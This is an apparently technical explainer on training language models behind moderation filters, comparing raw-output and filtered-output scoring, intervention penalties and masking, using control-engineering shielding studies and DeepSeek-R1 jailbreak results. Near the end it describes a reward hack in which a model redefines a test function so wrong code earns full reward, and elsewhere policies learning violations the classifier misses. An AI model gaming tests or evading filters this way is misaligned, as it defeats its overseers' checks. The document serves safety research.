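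The check's independence depends on what went into the reward. DeepSeek uses its V3 model to review risky conversations in the official service, and it also used V3's judgements to train R1's helpfulness reward model. V3 and R1 started from the same base model, too. If V3 tends to miss a certain kind of harm, the reward could encourage that harm and the filter could let it through.

Researchers can look for such shared errors by grading the same outputs with several classifiers. Mu and colleagues did this with 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their own grader rated 96.0% of the rule-based model's outputs free of disallowed content, compared with 95.9% for their moderation model and 95.2% for Meta's Llama Guard 2. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but for the model trained only on helpfulness, the same three tools gave 69.3%, 73.7% and 85.7%.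 Classifiers can therefore disagree widely about text from a policy that hasn't learned to avoid disallowed content.

The third argument is about what developers can see. *DeepSeek-R1* reports safety results with and without the risk-control system, both for ordinary test questions and for similar questions combined with a *jailbreak*, an instruction designed to get around safety training.

| System | Unsafe, direct questions | Rejected, direct questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Rejected, jailbreaks |
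|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

Jailbreaks more than triple the policy's own rate of unsafe answers (first row). With the risk-control system in place, they halve the unsafe share (second row), probably because they are more likely to trigger the system's keywords and reviewer. The second row alone would therefore make jailbreaks appear to improve safety.

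A developer could log the raw text under any arrangement, but training can't correct a violation that the reward model never receives. The raw text also matters for R1 because DeepSeek released the model's weights, so anyone who runs it on their own hardware gets unfiltered output, as in the first row of the table. DeepSeek advises developers who deploy the model to add a similar risk-control system.

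### What the policy doesn't learn

The same table shows that risk control lowers the unsafe share on direct questions by 16.7 percentage points but raises rejections by 21.7, so the share of safe and relevant answers falls from 69.2% to 64.2%. The filter replaces many bad answers, and some good ones, with mechanical refusals. In a multilingual test, *DeepSeek-R1* gives a refusal four points and a safe answer five.

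A policy that had learned what the filter does might have written safe answers to some of those questions. The worked example showed a large loss of this kind, but it was deliberately unfavorable to raw scoring because its reward model did not penalize violations. The loss shrinks as the policy produces fewer outputs that trigger the filter.

The clearest measured comparison comes from control engineering. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues trained controllers for five simulated systems, including a car that must follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. For each system, they built a shield by dividing the system's possible states into small cells and simulating every action from several points in each cell. The shield allows an action only if it leads to cells from which the controller can stay safe.

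Some controllers trained with the shield in place and could choose only among safe actions. Others trained without the shield, which corrected their actions only after training. The controllers shielded during training did better overall. On the car-following task, after 12,000 training episodes, their average cost was 6,912, which was 39% lower than the 11,371 for controllers shielded only after training. Brorholt and colleagues explain that a controller trained without the shield may rely on an unsafe strategy, which the shield then keeps interrupting. Experiments with a drone also suggest that shielding during training works better.

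They also tried to repair the mismatch without retraining the controller. When the shield steps in, several safe actions may be available, and the baseline picks one at random. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost cut the total by only 5%, to 10,768, while the number of interventions per run rose from 13.5 to 17.4. Choosing actions to minimise interventions raised the cost slightly. Most of the loss came from the controller's own strategy, so a better shield couldn't recover it.

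Two differences limit how far this applies to language models. First, the shield in training removed unsafe options before the controller chose, rather than replacing its choice afterwards, so the controller was always scored on the actions it took. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to stop the policy from producing flagged text at all, which is harder than replacing the text afterwards. Second, the controller has to keep driving from wherever each correction leaves the car, while an awkward replacement for a chatbot's single answer affects only that answer.

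### How much a better filter can recover

Hu and colleagues, from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, measured the loss a filter causes around a model that already has safety training, and how much of that loss developers can undo by handling flagged text better. They changed the filter but didn't train the models that wrote the answers, so the study doesn't compare raw with filtered scoring.

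Their internal benchmark has 1,250 single-turn English conversations. Annotators wrote the prompts to include far more harmful material than ordinary traffic does. GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the answers, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service was the filter, and people labelled the results. A second test used 5,654 public prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, with answers from GPT-5, a different filter and automatic grading. A conversation counts as *useful* if the user sees a harmless, relevant response, and as *harmful* if the user sees a harmful one. Both rates are shares of all conversations.

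| Where the filter acts | Useful, internal | Harmful, internal | Useful, public | Harmful, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, blocking | 47.8% | 1.28% | 84.3% | 0.28% |
| Response only, blocking | 85.7% | 2.40% | 92.6% | 0.62% |
| Prompt and response, blocking | 45.8% | 0.96% | 83.2% | 0.19% |
| Response only, rewriting | 95.0% | 2.40% | 96.0% | 0.62% |

Filtering only the response kept far more useful answers than filtering the prompt, but it also let through more harmful ones. A plausible reason, according to Hu and colleagues, is that the language model already handles most harmful requests safely. A filter that checks only the prompt blocks those requests anyway, so the user never gets the safe answer the model would have written. This supports the idea behind raw scoring, which is that training makes the policy's own text safe and the filter catches what is left. The best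 placement still depends on how much harm a developer will accept. If no more than 1% of the internal conversations may end with a harmful response, only filtering both the prompt and the response meets that limit.

Rewriting reduced the share of blocked conversations on the internal benchmark from 9.6% to 0.24%. People reviewed the 117 rewrites that users would have seen and judged all of them safe and relevant. These labels may slightly overstate the quality of the rewrites, because a refusal that includes an explanation counts as relevant. In a separate review of 109 examples, 72 were refusals, which cut the average response from 326 words to 61. Some rewrites on topics related to self-harm also left out information about crisis support.

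With the car-following controller, changing how the shield chose its corrections recovered only a small part of the loss. Here, a better replacement for flagged text recovered all of the loss without retraining. The experiments with controllers therefore probably overstate the loss from raw scoring for a well-trained chatbot that gives single answers. They may be a better guide to AI agents, which act in many steps. Hu and colleagues warn that a filter on an agent's response may run only after the agent's actions have had effects.

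Their counts also give a rough idea of what this filter would have done inside a training loop. Without it, 46 of the 1,250 responses were harmful. By the human labels, 16 of the 120 responses it flagged were harmful and 104 were acceptable. It missed the other 30 harmful responses. If a developer had scored the filtered text while training these models, about 87% of the filter's interventions would have given an acceptable answer the score of a refusal, and about two thirds of the harmful answers would have reached the reward model unchanged. The benchmark isn't ordinary traffic, and another filter might do much better. But as a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer real violations, so false alarms make up a larger share of the filter's effect on the reward.

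## Scoring the filtered output: the filter as part of the environment

When a filter replaces the policy's choice, that choice never takes effect, so it is not obvious what reward it should receive. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) raised this question for simulated robots, games and control systems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Many later methods follow one of their two answers.

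### What a replaced action should earn

In one of their examples, the learner controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to two litres can flow in per second, so opening the valve at 95 litres could make the tank overflow before the learner is allowed to close it again. To prevent this, the shield keeps the valve closed whenever the level is above 93 litres.

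Suppose the learner picks "open" at 95 litres and the shield executes "closed". The learner credits "closed" with the reward that follows. For "open", Alshiekh and colleagues give two options. The learner can assign it a punishment, and so learn that opening the valve at that level is unsafe without the tank ever overflowing. Or it can give "open" the same reward as "closed". An optimal policy may then include unsafe choices, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

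Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. This is clear when the two actions share a reward, but punishing unsafe actions doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids all of them. The learner may, for example, have tried some too rarely to learn that they are punished.

For a language model, the punishment corresponds to an intervention penalty, and sharing the reward corresponds to scoring the filtered output. Sharing the reward can work better than punishment while the shield is on. In one test, a robot had to cross a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. The learner could submit a ranked list of up to three moves, and the shield executed the first safe one. Only the version with three ranked moves and no punishment found the best path.

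### The filtered decision process

The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. Oh and colleagues make the filter part of this description. If the learner proposes action *a* in state *s*, the filter executes φ(s, a), and the learner faces the reward and transition rule

$$r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad P_\phi(\cdot \mid s,a) = P(\cdot \mid s,\phi(s,a))$$

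The learning algorithm needs no information about the filter. It proposes actions and receives rewards as in any other environment, except that no proposed action can have an unsafe effect. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, *s* is the prompt, *a* is the raw output, and φ(s, a) is the filtered output. The transition rule is unnecessary because the episode ends with the answer.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same framework to language models. It divides a safety filter into a monitor that evaluates proposed actions, a fallback that supplies safe ones, and a rule for when to switch. It argues that most existing guardrails for language models have only the monitor.

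Oh and colleagues call a filter *perfect* if it always executes a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. An action counts as safe only if the system can avoid violations indefinitely afterwards. They prove that with a perfect filter, no violation occurs during training, whatever algorithm the developer uses. Algorithms known to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converge on the filtered one. A policy that is close to optimal in the filtered process is equally close to the best safe policy in the original task, provided it runs through the same filter.

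The last result holds because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so every safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. The best filtered reward is therefore at least as high as the best safe reward, and it can't be higher because only safe actions are executed. Filtering therefore doesn't reduce final performance, contrary to a common belief in the field.

The guarantee applies to the policy and filter together and does not cover the actions the policy proposes. A policy that always proposes unsafe actions can still be optimal if the filter replaces each one with the best safe action.

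### What changes when the filter is a text classifier

Moderation classifiers violate both parts of the definition of a perfect filter. A false positive blocks a safe answer, and if that was the best safe answer to the prompt, the policy can no longer reach the best safe reward. A missed violation is worse because it can make the best filtered reward higher than the best safe reward. In that case, the policy can reach the best filtered reward only by breaking the content policy, so training to the optimum, which is desirable under a perfect filter, teaches it to produce violations that the classifier misses.

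Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle a track without hitting anything. One filter checked each action by simulating what would follow, and the car had no violations in five training runs per task. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of safety. It let some violations through, but fewer than occurred with two methods that trained without a filter, and the car's final performance matched or exceeded theirs.

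This is encouraging, but hitting a wall did not in itself earn the car any reward, whereas a missed violation can earn a language model the top score, as in the worked example.

The theorem also assumes that the filter doesn't change over time, whereas developers regularly update moderation classifiers. A rewriter that produces different text each time is less of a problem, because the convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues allows random replacements as long as their probabilities stay fixed. Training must also start from situations in which a safe action exists, which is easier to ensure with text than with robots because a chatbot can always refuse.

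The theorem doesn't cover the effect of the KL penalty. Raw outputs that the filter turns into the same text earn the same reward, so under the optimal policy they keep their original proportions relative to each other. Users therefore see the same results as if training had started from the original model with the filter attached. Every caught violation counts as a refusal in that starting point, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to it. In the worked example with four outputs, users of the policy trained on blocked text got refusals 9.5% of the time, compared with about 3% if the original model could never have produced the caught violation. Even a flawless blocking filter can therefore make the system refuse more often, though this effect disappears as β approaches zero.

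### A current method: FAITH

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy through a neural-network filter. One network estimates the worst harm that could follow from an action, and another learns to correct actions as little as possible while keeping that estimate acceptable. The policy learns from the task reward alone, using PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. Safety affects its training only through the filter's corrections, which change what happens when the policy acts.

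They tested this on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk while keeping its whole body out of protected areas. The filtered policy stayed out in 99.95% of episodes, compared with 80% for an unfiltered policy, and earned 97% as much reward. A hard push may leave the robot with no safe action, in which case the filter looks for the least harmful one. In some of these tests, the robot fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance.

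The most relevant result comes from a simpler task, in which a simulated car drives in circles. Training the policy through the filter gave an average return (total reward per episode) of 19.2. When Zhang and colleagues removed this part of the method, so that the policy couldn't adapt to the filter, the return fell to 9.0. The share of safe episodes also fell, from 100% to 98.4%, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions and made the filter harder to train. Each figure comes from three training runs. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem of Oh and colleagues to their method, but they point out that it isn't a guarantee for the actual robot, since a learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

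### Action aliasing

A filter inside the loop also removes information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the largest safe motor force is 10, requests for 12, 50 and 200 all become 10, so they have the same effect and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

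Many control algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward will follow from an action. The policy then shifts its actions in the direction that raises the estimate. A perfectly accurate critic gives all aliased actions the same estimate, so there is no slope to move the policy from 200 towards 12. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *flat-lining critic*. They demonstrate it on a simulated quadrotor, where the policy had settled on an unsafe action after 50 updates, and projecting that action onto the safe region didn't give the best safe action. Errors in the critic can help by accident, because they may leave some slope.

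Blocking text causes a more extreme form of aliasing than projecting actions does. Projection moves unsafe actions in different directions to different points on the edge of the safe region, which preserves some information about the original action, whereas blocking replaces every flagged output with the same refusal. A useful safety answer with one detail too many then gets the same reward as full instructions for causing harm, so the reward doesn't show that the safety answer was nearly acceptable. A rewriter that keeps most of the original content would preserve more of the difference between the two.

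A developer can also treat the filter as the last layer of the policy, rather than as part of the environment, and compute gradients through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same either way. But learning differs for policies that always choose the same action in a given state, because the gradient through the filter vanishes in the aliased direction however good the critic is. In their tests on four control tasks, the version with the filter in the environment often did better when neither version had a remedy for aliasing. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.

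The distinction makes no difference for algorithms that sample actions at random from the policy and compute advantages from a critic that estimates the value of the state rather than the action. Both versions then use the same sampled actions, rewards and probabilities of the raw actions. Markgraf and colleagues prove that every update is identical, so training ends with the same policy.

Their proof doesn't cover GRPO, but GRPO also samples from the policy and has no critic that evaluates individual actions. For a single answer, the basic gradient shows why the same reasoning should hold:

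$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(f(y))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(f(y))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The left side is the direction that improves the average score of the filtered output. The right side pairs each filtered output's score with the probability of the raw text it came from. Scoring the raw text this way gives the correct gradient if the developer wants to improve the policy and filter as a single system, but the wrong one if the developer wants the policy's own text to be good.

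The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action, because the critic would otherwise credit outcomes to actions that never happened. This advice matters for algorithms that estimate the effects of executed actions. GRPO has no such critic, so it doesn't face the problem in that form.

### Tied groups in GRPO

In GRPO, aliasing produces groups of answers with tied rewards, which give no learning signal. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt that has no safe useful answer. Five are violations, which the filter replaces with refusals, and three are already refusals. If the reward model gives every refusal the same score, all eight rewards tie, and the policy learns nothing about the difference between a violation and a refusal, even though it produced both.

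*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts with such ties "zero-variance prompts". They also occur in mathematics training when all answers are right or all are wrong. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as an advantage, because GRPO automatically concentrates on prompts at the edge of the policy's ability. With a blocking filter, the effect is less desirable because the prompts that drop out are often the most dangerous ones.

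How often a group is tied depends on the share of answers that are blocked or refusals. If that share is 50%, a group of eight is tied only about 0.4% of the time. This rises to 43% of the time when the share is 90%, and to about 92% when it is 99%. The KL penalty still acts on a tied group and pulls the policy towards the starting model, including that model's tendency to write violations.

Near-ties may cause more trouble than exact ties. The filter's standard refusal and the policy's own refusals are worded differently, so a real reward model will probably score them slightly differently. GRPO magnifies such differences because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the filter replaces seven violations with its standard refusal, which scores 0.20, and the eighth output is the policy's own refusal, which scores 0.21. The policy's refusal gets an advantage of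 about +2.6 and each violation gets about −0.4, so the policy learns to refuse. If the policy's refusal scores 0.19 instead, the signs reverse and the update reinforces all seven violations. A developer who scores filtered text should therefore check how the reward model scores the filter's standard refusal.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a simple fix for exact ties in tasks with right and wrong answers. It replaces the group average with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always gets +1 and an incorrect one −1. A group in which every answer fails then still pushes the policy to try something else. That could help when a prompt has a safe, useful answer that the policy hasn't found. It doesn't help when the policy should refuse, because blocked violations and good refusals would still get the same value.

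### The drone experiment

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a policy gains from training with a filter and how badly it performs once the filter is removed. They trained controllers for a simulated drone that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The drone earned up to one point at each of 250 steps, depending on how close it was to the planned path. It also had to stay within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following it exactly would have violated them.

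The filter simulated the drone's motion 20 steps ahead and changed the controller's commands as little as possible to keep the drone within the limits. When training with the filter, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues paired the controller's original command with the reward for the corrected one. For a language model, this means scoring the filtered output. They also subtracted from the reward a penalty equal to a weight times the squared size of the correction, and started every episode from a state in which the filter could keep the drone safe.

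For comparison, they trained other controllers without the filter, some with a fixed penalty for each step outside the limits. They trained each version five times with PPO and tested it from 100 starting points, both with and without the filter.

| Training | Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Without filter | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 |
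| Without filter | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Without filter | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| With filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The penalty weights aren't comparable between the two kinds of training, because one penalises violations and the other penalises corrections. The returns in the table exclude all penalties.

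The controller in the first row was trained without a filter, and its return fell from 222.1 to 200.2 when the researchers added one. Part of its original score came from flying outside the limits. With the filter on, it also kept issuing commands that would have crossed them, and the constant corrections made its flight jerky. Training with the filter and a weight of 0.1 raised the return to 212.6 and cut violations during training from 82.8% of steps to about 0.2%.

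Without the filter, the same controller scored 11.2, about what a drone would score in 0.2 seconds of perfect tracking. It had learned to give commands that worked only after correction, and its penalty was so weak that it did little to discourage them.

With a weight of 10, the drone still needed the filter, but a developer who looked only at the average return, which is 210.7 in both columns, would have concluded otherwise. Results varied far more without the filter, with a standard deviation of 50.0 compared with 14.0, and the drone still broke its limits. Every other version also broke its limits without the filter, though larger penalties led to fewer violations.

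The gain from training with the filter is smaller than it appears from the first row. A controller trained without the filter but penalised for violations had a return of 210.3 once the filter was added. The best controller trained with the filter had a return of 214.1, about 2% higher, and both figures have standard deviations of around 14. The equivalent for a language model is to score the raw output with a reward that penalises violations, as published pipelines do.

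Flights with a real drone, five per controller, gave similar results. Out of a possible 375 points, the controller trained without the filter or a penalty scored 263.5, the one trained with only a violation penalty scored 311.7, and those trained with the filter scored between 305.5 and 316.1.

### When dependence on the filter matters

A policy depends on its filter if it needs the filter to be safe or to do its job. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers on three simulated tasks and tested them with the filter on and off. They found that controllers sometimes become dependent on the filter.

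In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, controllers trained with one type of filter and no penalty for its interventions docked successfully in 92% of tests with the filter and 34% without it. Controllers that balanced a pendulum did equally well with or without the filter. The reward in that task is highest when the pendulum is upright, far from the limit at which the filter acts, so a good controller probably rarely needs it. Even on the docking task, some training runs produced controllers that depended on the filter and others didn't, although only the random seed differed. Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely.

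None of these experiments used a language model, but the pendulum result suggests when a language model might avoid becoming dependent on the filter. If the reward model already scores safe answers higher for most prompts, training gives the policy little incentive to write text that the filter would change. Dependence is more likely when the highest-scoring raw text is a violation, or when a violation and a refusal get the same score.

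How the developer deploys the policy determines whether its dependence on the filter is harmful. A company that runs the model only on its own servers, always behind the filter it trained with, may accept the dependence. Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying robots with the same filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also consider dependence acceptable if the filter stays on.

Dependence on the filter is harder to accept if the developer releases the model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, or offers one policy in several products with different safeguards. It is also harder to accept if staff use the policy internally without a filter.

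Changing the filter can cause problems even if the developer never removes it. Suppose the threshold for blocking rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Texts with harm scores between the two values now reach users, but in training they received the same reward as any other blocked text, so training didn't favor them over texts that scored 0.95. If the threshold falls instead, the filter starts blocking answers that training had rewarded. The developer could retrain the policy behind the new filter. In FAITH's driving task, policies trained from scratch through a finished filter had a return of 18.5 and no violations, nearly matching policies trained alongside the filter. That result doesn't show how a policy trained with one filter would behave behind another.

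A policy's dependence on the filter also lets more violations reach users while the filter is in place. Suppose the filter misses one violation in 20. If the policy writes violations in response to 6% of a set of harmful prompts, users see them for 0.3% of those prompts. If the policy has come to depend on the filter and writes violations for 60% of the prompts, users see them for 3%.

Some engineers train with a filter so that they can remove it later. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted a humanoid robot to operate without one because its computing power was limited and its sensors were noisy. They warn that a policy trained only with a filter may never learn the safety rule, so they added a reward for staying away from danger. The robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. The added reward depends on what the policy proposed before the filter corrected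 it, so this method does more than score the filtered output.

Before relying on such a policy, a developer can compare its behaviour with the filter on and off, as Hamilton and colleagues did. The drone results show that the comparison has to measure violations as well as average reward. Running a robot without the filter can be dangerous outside a simulator, but a language model's developer can generate raw answers to harmful prompts and grade them without showing them to any user.

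## Blocked outputs: penalise them or leave them out of the update

When a filter replaces an output with a refusal, the developer can give the output the refusal's score, lower that score further with an intervention penalty, or drop the output from the update. The penalty teaches the policy to avoid such outputs. If the output is dropped, the policy learns nothing from it directly. Researchers have compared the last two methods on language models, but with rules other than a content policy, such as length limits and bans on cheating in programming tasks.

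### Constant and proportional penalties

The worked example used a constant penalty, *c*. A proportional penalty subtracts more for a larger correction:

$$r'(y) = r(f(y)) - w\, d(y, f(y))$$

Here *d* measures the size of the correction and *w* is a weight. A developer can also subtract either penalty from the score of the raw output, as in the language-model experiments below.

The penalty in the drone experiment grew with the square of the distance between the proposed motor command and the executed one. Text has no equally obvious measure of the size of a correction. One candidate is edit distance, the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the raw output into the filtered one. It could suit a rewriting filter, but it doesn't track harm well, since adding the single word "never" can turn dangerous advice into a safety warning. It works badly with a blocking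 filter, which replaces every flagged output with the same short refusal. The edit distance then mostly reflects the length of the raw output, so the policy would learn to write shorter violations.

The penalty could also be the classifier's harm score, or the amount by which it exceeds the threshold, *t(y)* − τ. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that scores 0.55 would lose little and one that scores 0.95 would lose a lot. Blocking erases the differences between blocked outputs, and this penalty restores some of them if the score reflects how harmful a text is and not just how confident the classifier is.

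GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which limits the effect of making a constant penalty larger. In the household-cleaner example, the refusal that replaces answer A scores 0.2 and the other three answers score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Subtracting a penalty of 0.5 from the refusal's score gives A an advantage of −1.70 and the others +0.85, +0.57 and +0.28. A penalty of 10 changes A's advantage only to −1.73, but the others get +0.60, +0.58 and +0.55. With the larger penalty, the update discourages A about as much but hardly distinguishes the best remaining answer from the worst.

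### How penalties compare with other training records

Krasowski and colleagues compared a training record that uses a constant version of their adaption penalty with three others. The naive record has no penalty, the safe-action record credits the executed action instead of the one the learner chose, and "both" combines the safe-action record with the penalised one.

The benchmark had two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that moved in two dimensions. Krasowski and colleagues trained controllers with five algorithms, two of them versions of PPO, and used ten random seeds for each. Some filters replaced an unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one, and others projected it onto the nearest safe one.

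On the drone task, the penalty gave the highest average reward with both types of filter, higher than the same algorithms got when trained without a filter. It also led to the fewest interventions. The naive record did much worse with projection than with replacement. Learning from the safe action, alone or together with the penalised one, helped with projection but hurt with replacement.

Penalties made little difference on the easier pendulum task. With projection and continuous-action PPO, the final average reward was −0.07 with the penalty and −0.06 with the naive record, and neither controller needed the filter any more. Learning only from the safe action gave −1.14, and the filter still intervened in 76% of steps. Like rewritten text, the replacement actions didn't come from the policy, although PPO assumes they did. A penalty avoids this problem because the update still uses the policy's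 own output.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty where possible, but warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning and that reward hacking could make the scheme fail altogether. Their filters never let an unsafe action through, whereas a moderation classifier can miss violations, which then go unpenalised.

### A shield that reports what it blocks

A penalty might also prepare a policy to work without its filter. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this with a two-player version of *Snake*. Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the opponent. At each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a collision within the next few steps and blocked corridors that were too dangerous.

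Some agents couldn't choose the blocked corridors and received no information about them, so these actions never entered the learning process, much as if the trainer had dropped them. Other agents had an "informed" shield, which gave them a reward of −100 for every blocked corridor. One group of agents trained without a shield and learned about collisions by losing games.

In the riskier of two versions of the game, the agents earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat. After 270,000 training steps, Könighofer and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict shield.

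| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict, not informed | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, −100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient, −100 per blocked action | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. Without it, the agent that had received no information lost the most. It had 172 fewer wins than the agent trained without a shield. The penalty with the strict shield recovered 78 of these, a little under half.

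Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty was hard to learn from because it punished choices that might lead to a collision later, rather than the moves that caused one. That explanation applies less to a chatbot's single answer, because the flagged text already contains the violation. But the agents had an advantage over a language model, because the informed shield penalised every blocked option at a crossing, including those the agent hadn't tried. A text filter can penalise only what the policy has written.

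### Why dropping gives a flagged output no push

Suppose the policy chooses from a fixed list of outputs, and each output *k* has an adjustable number *z_k*, called its *logit*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, so raising one logit makes that output more likely relative to the others:

$$\pi(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[y = k] - \pi(k)$$

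The term **1**[*y* = *k*] equals one if *y* and *k* are the same output and zero otherwise. Now suppose the filter always flags output *v*. The trainer drops the flagged samples and subtracts the mean reward of the kept ones, *b*, from each kept reward. The update to *v*'s logit is proportional to

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}} (r_i - b)\big(\mathbf{1}[y_i = v] - \pi(v)\big) \;=\; -\pi(v) \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}} (r_i - b) \;=\; 0$$

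None of the kept samples is *v*, so the first term in the second bracket is always zero. Differences from a mean add up to zero, so the rest is zero too. The update is therefore zero in every batch, and so in expectation. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't change this.

The reward therefore gives the policy no direct incentive to avoid or disguise *v*. However, training can still reinforce a missed violation because it stays in the batch.

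The result holds only if the trainer drops the flagged samples before calculating the mean. Dropping a high-scoring violation afterwards makes it more likely. In the household-cleaner example, the raw scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.6. If the trainer drops A only after calculating this mean, the other three answers differ from the mean by 0, −0.1 and −0.2. These differences add up to −0.3, so A's logit gets a positive push of 0.3 times A's probability.

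Even with the correct mean, *v*'s probability can change, because the probabilities must add up to one. In the four-output example, a plain policy-gradient update makes the caught violation V slightly less likely at first. If refusals started at 40% and the safe useful answer at only 10%, V would become more likely. Training would move probability away from the common, low-scoring refusals, and some of it would go to V.

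A KL penalty that covers all outputs gives training a definite end point. Dropping a flagged output has the same effect on the update as giving it the average reward of the kept ones, since both give it an advantage of zero. In the four-output example with β = 0.2, that average ends at about 0.80, and the policy converges to 59% V, 3.3% missed violations, 36% safe useful answers and 1.2% refusals. Scoring the blocked text led to only 6.7% V, so with dropping the filter has to block far more outputs, and the policy would do badly without the filter.

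For prompts with no safe useful answer, the kept samples may all be refusals with similar scores. The policy then gets no signal to write refusals instead of violations. An intervention penalty would provide that signal.

Dropping blocked outputs from the update raises the average reward of the outputs that pass the filter, whatever share passes. This resembles a shield that removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) points out that such a shield needs a learning algorithm that can account for the restriction. A shield that corrects actions afterwards works with any algorithm but may bias the learning signal.

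Because a language model's outputs share parameters, reinforcing a kept answer can also make a similar flagged answer more likely.

### Answers that exceed a length limit

A similar choice arises in mathematics training, where the system cuts off any answer that reaches a length limit. A trainer can penalise the cut-off answers or mask them, which means leaving them out of the update. The limit applies to length rather than content, and it catches every answer that is too long. But it can also cut off sound reasoning that needed more space, just as a moderation classifier can flag a harmless answer.

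*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, initially penalised answers that were cut off for length. Its developers suspected that penalising good reasoning for being too long confused the model. When they masked the cut-off answers, leaving them out of the update, training became more stable. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, also improved from 30% to 36% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

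They also introduced a proportional penalty, which they added to the reward for a correct or incorrect answer. In their experiments, with length |y| in tokens, it was

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\[6pt] -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

For example, an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. An unrelated change had raised the score from 36% to 38%, and adding this penalty raised it to 41%. Because the developers added the techniques one after another, the results don't show whether masking or the proportional penalty would work better alone.

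Later experiments support the conclusion that leaving outputs out of the update doesn't teach the model to avoid them. *VL Norm* (2025) tested masking and the proportional penalty with a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. Masking produced the longest answers, probably because answers over the limit were no longer penalised. The proportional penalty produced the shortest, which limited how much the model could explore. Neither technique improved performance in that setting.

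*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) warns that penalising cut-off answers can add a lot of noise to training. Yet penalising these answers gave better results than masking them in a late training stage with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, particularly on programming tests, and the model wrote more concisely. A plausible reason is that fewer sound answers exceed a generous limit, so a larger share of the penalties is deserved. By the same reasoning, penalties should work better with a content filter that rarely flags acceptable text.

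### Penalising or screening out reward hacks

A closer comparison comes from a programming task with a loophole. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to solve LeetCode problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real tests, so a wrong solution could earn full reward. Before training, the model tried this in about 0.09% of answers. After 200 training steps without countermeasures, it exploited the loophole in about 79% of test answers.

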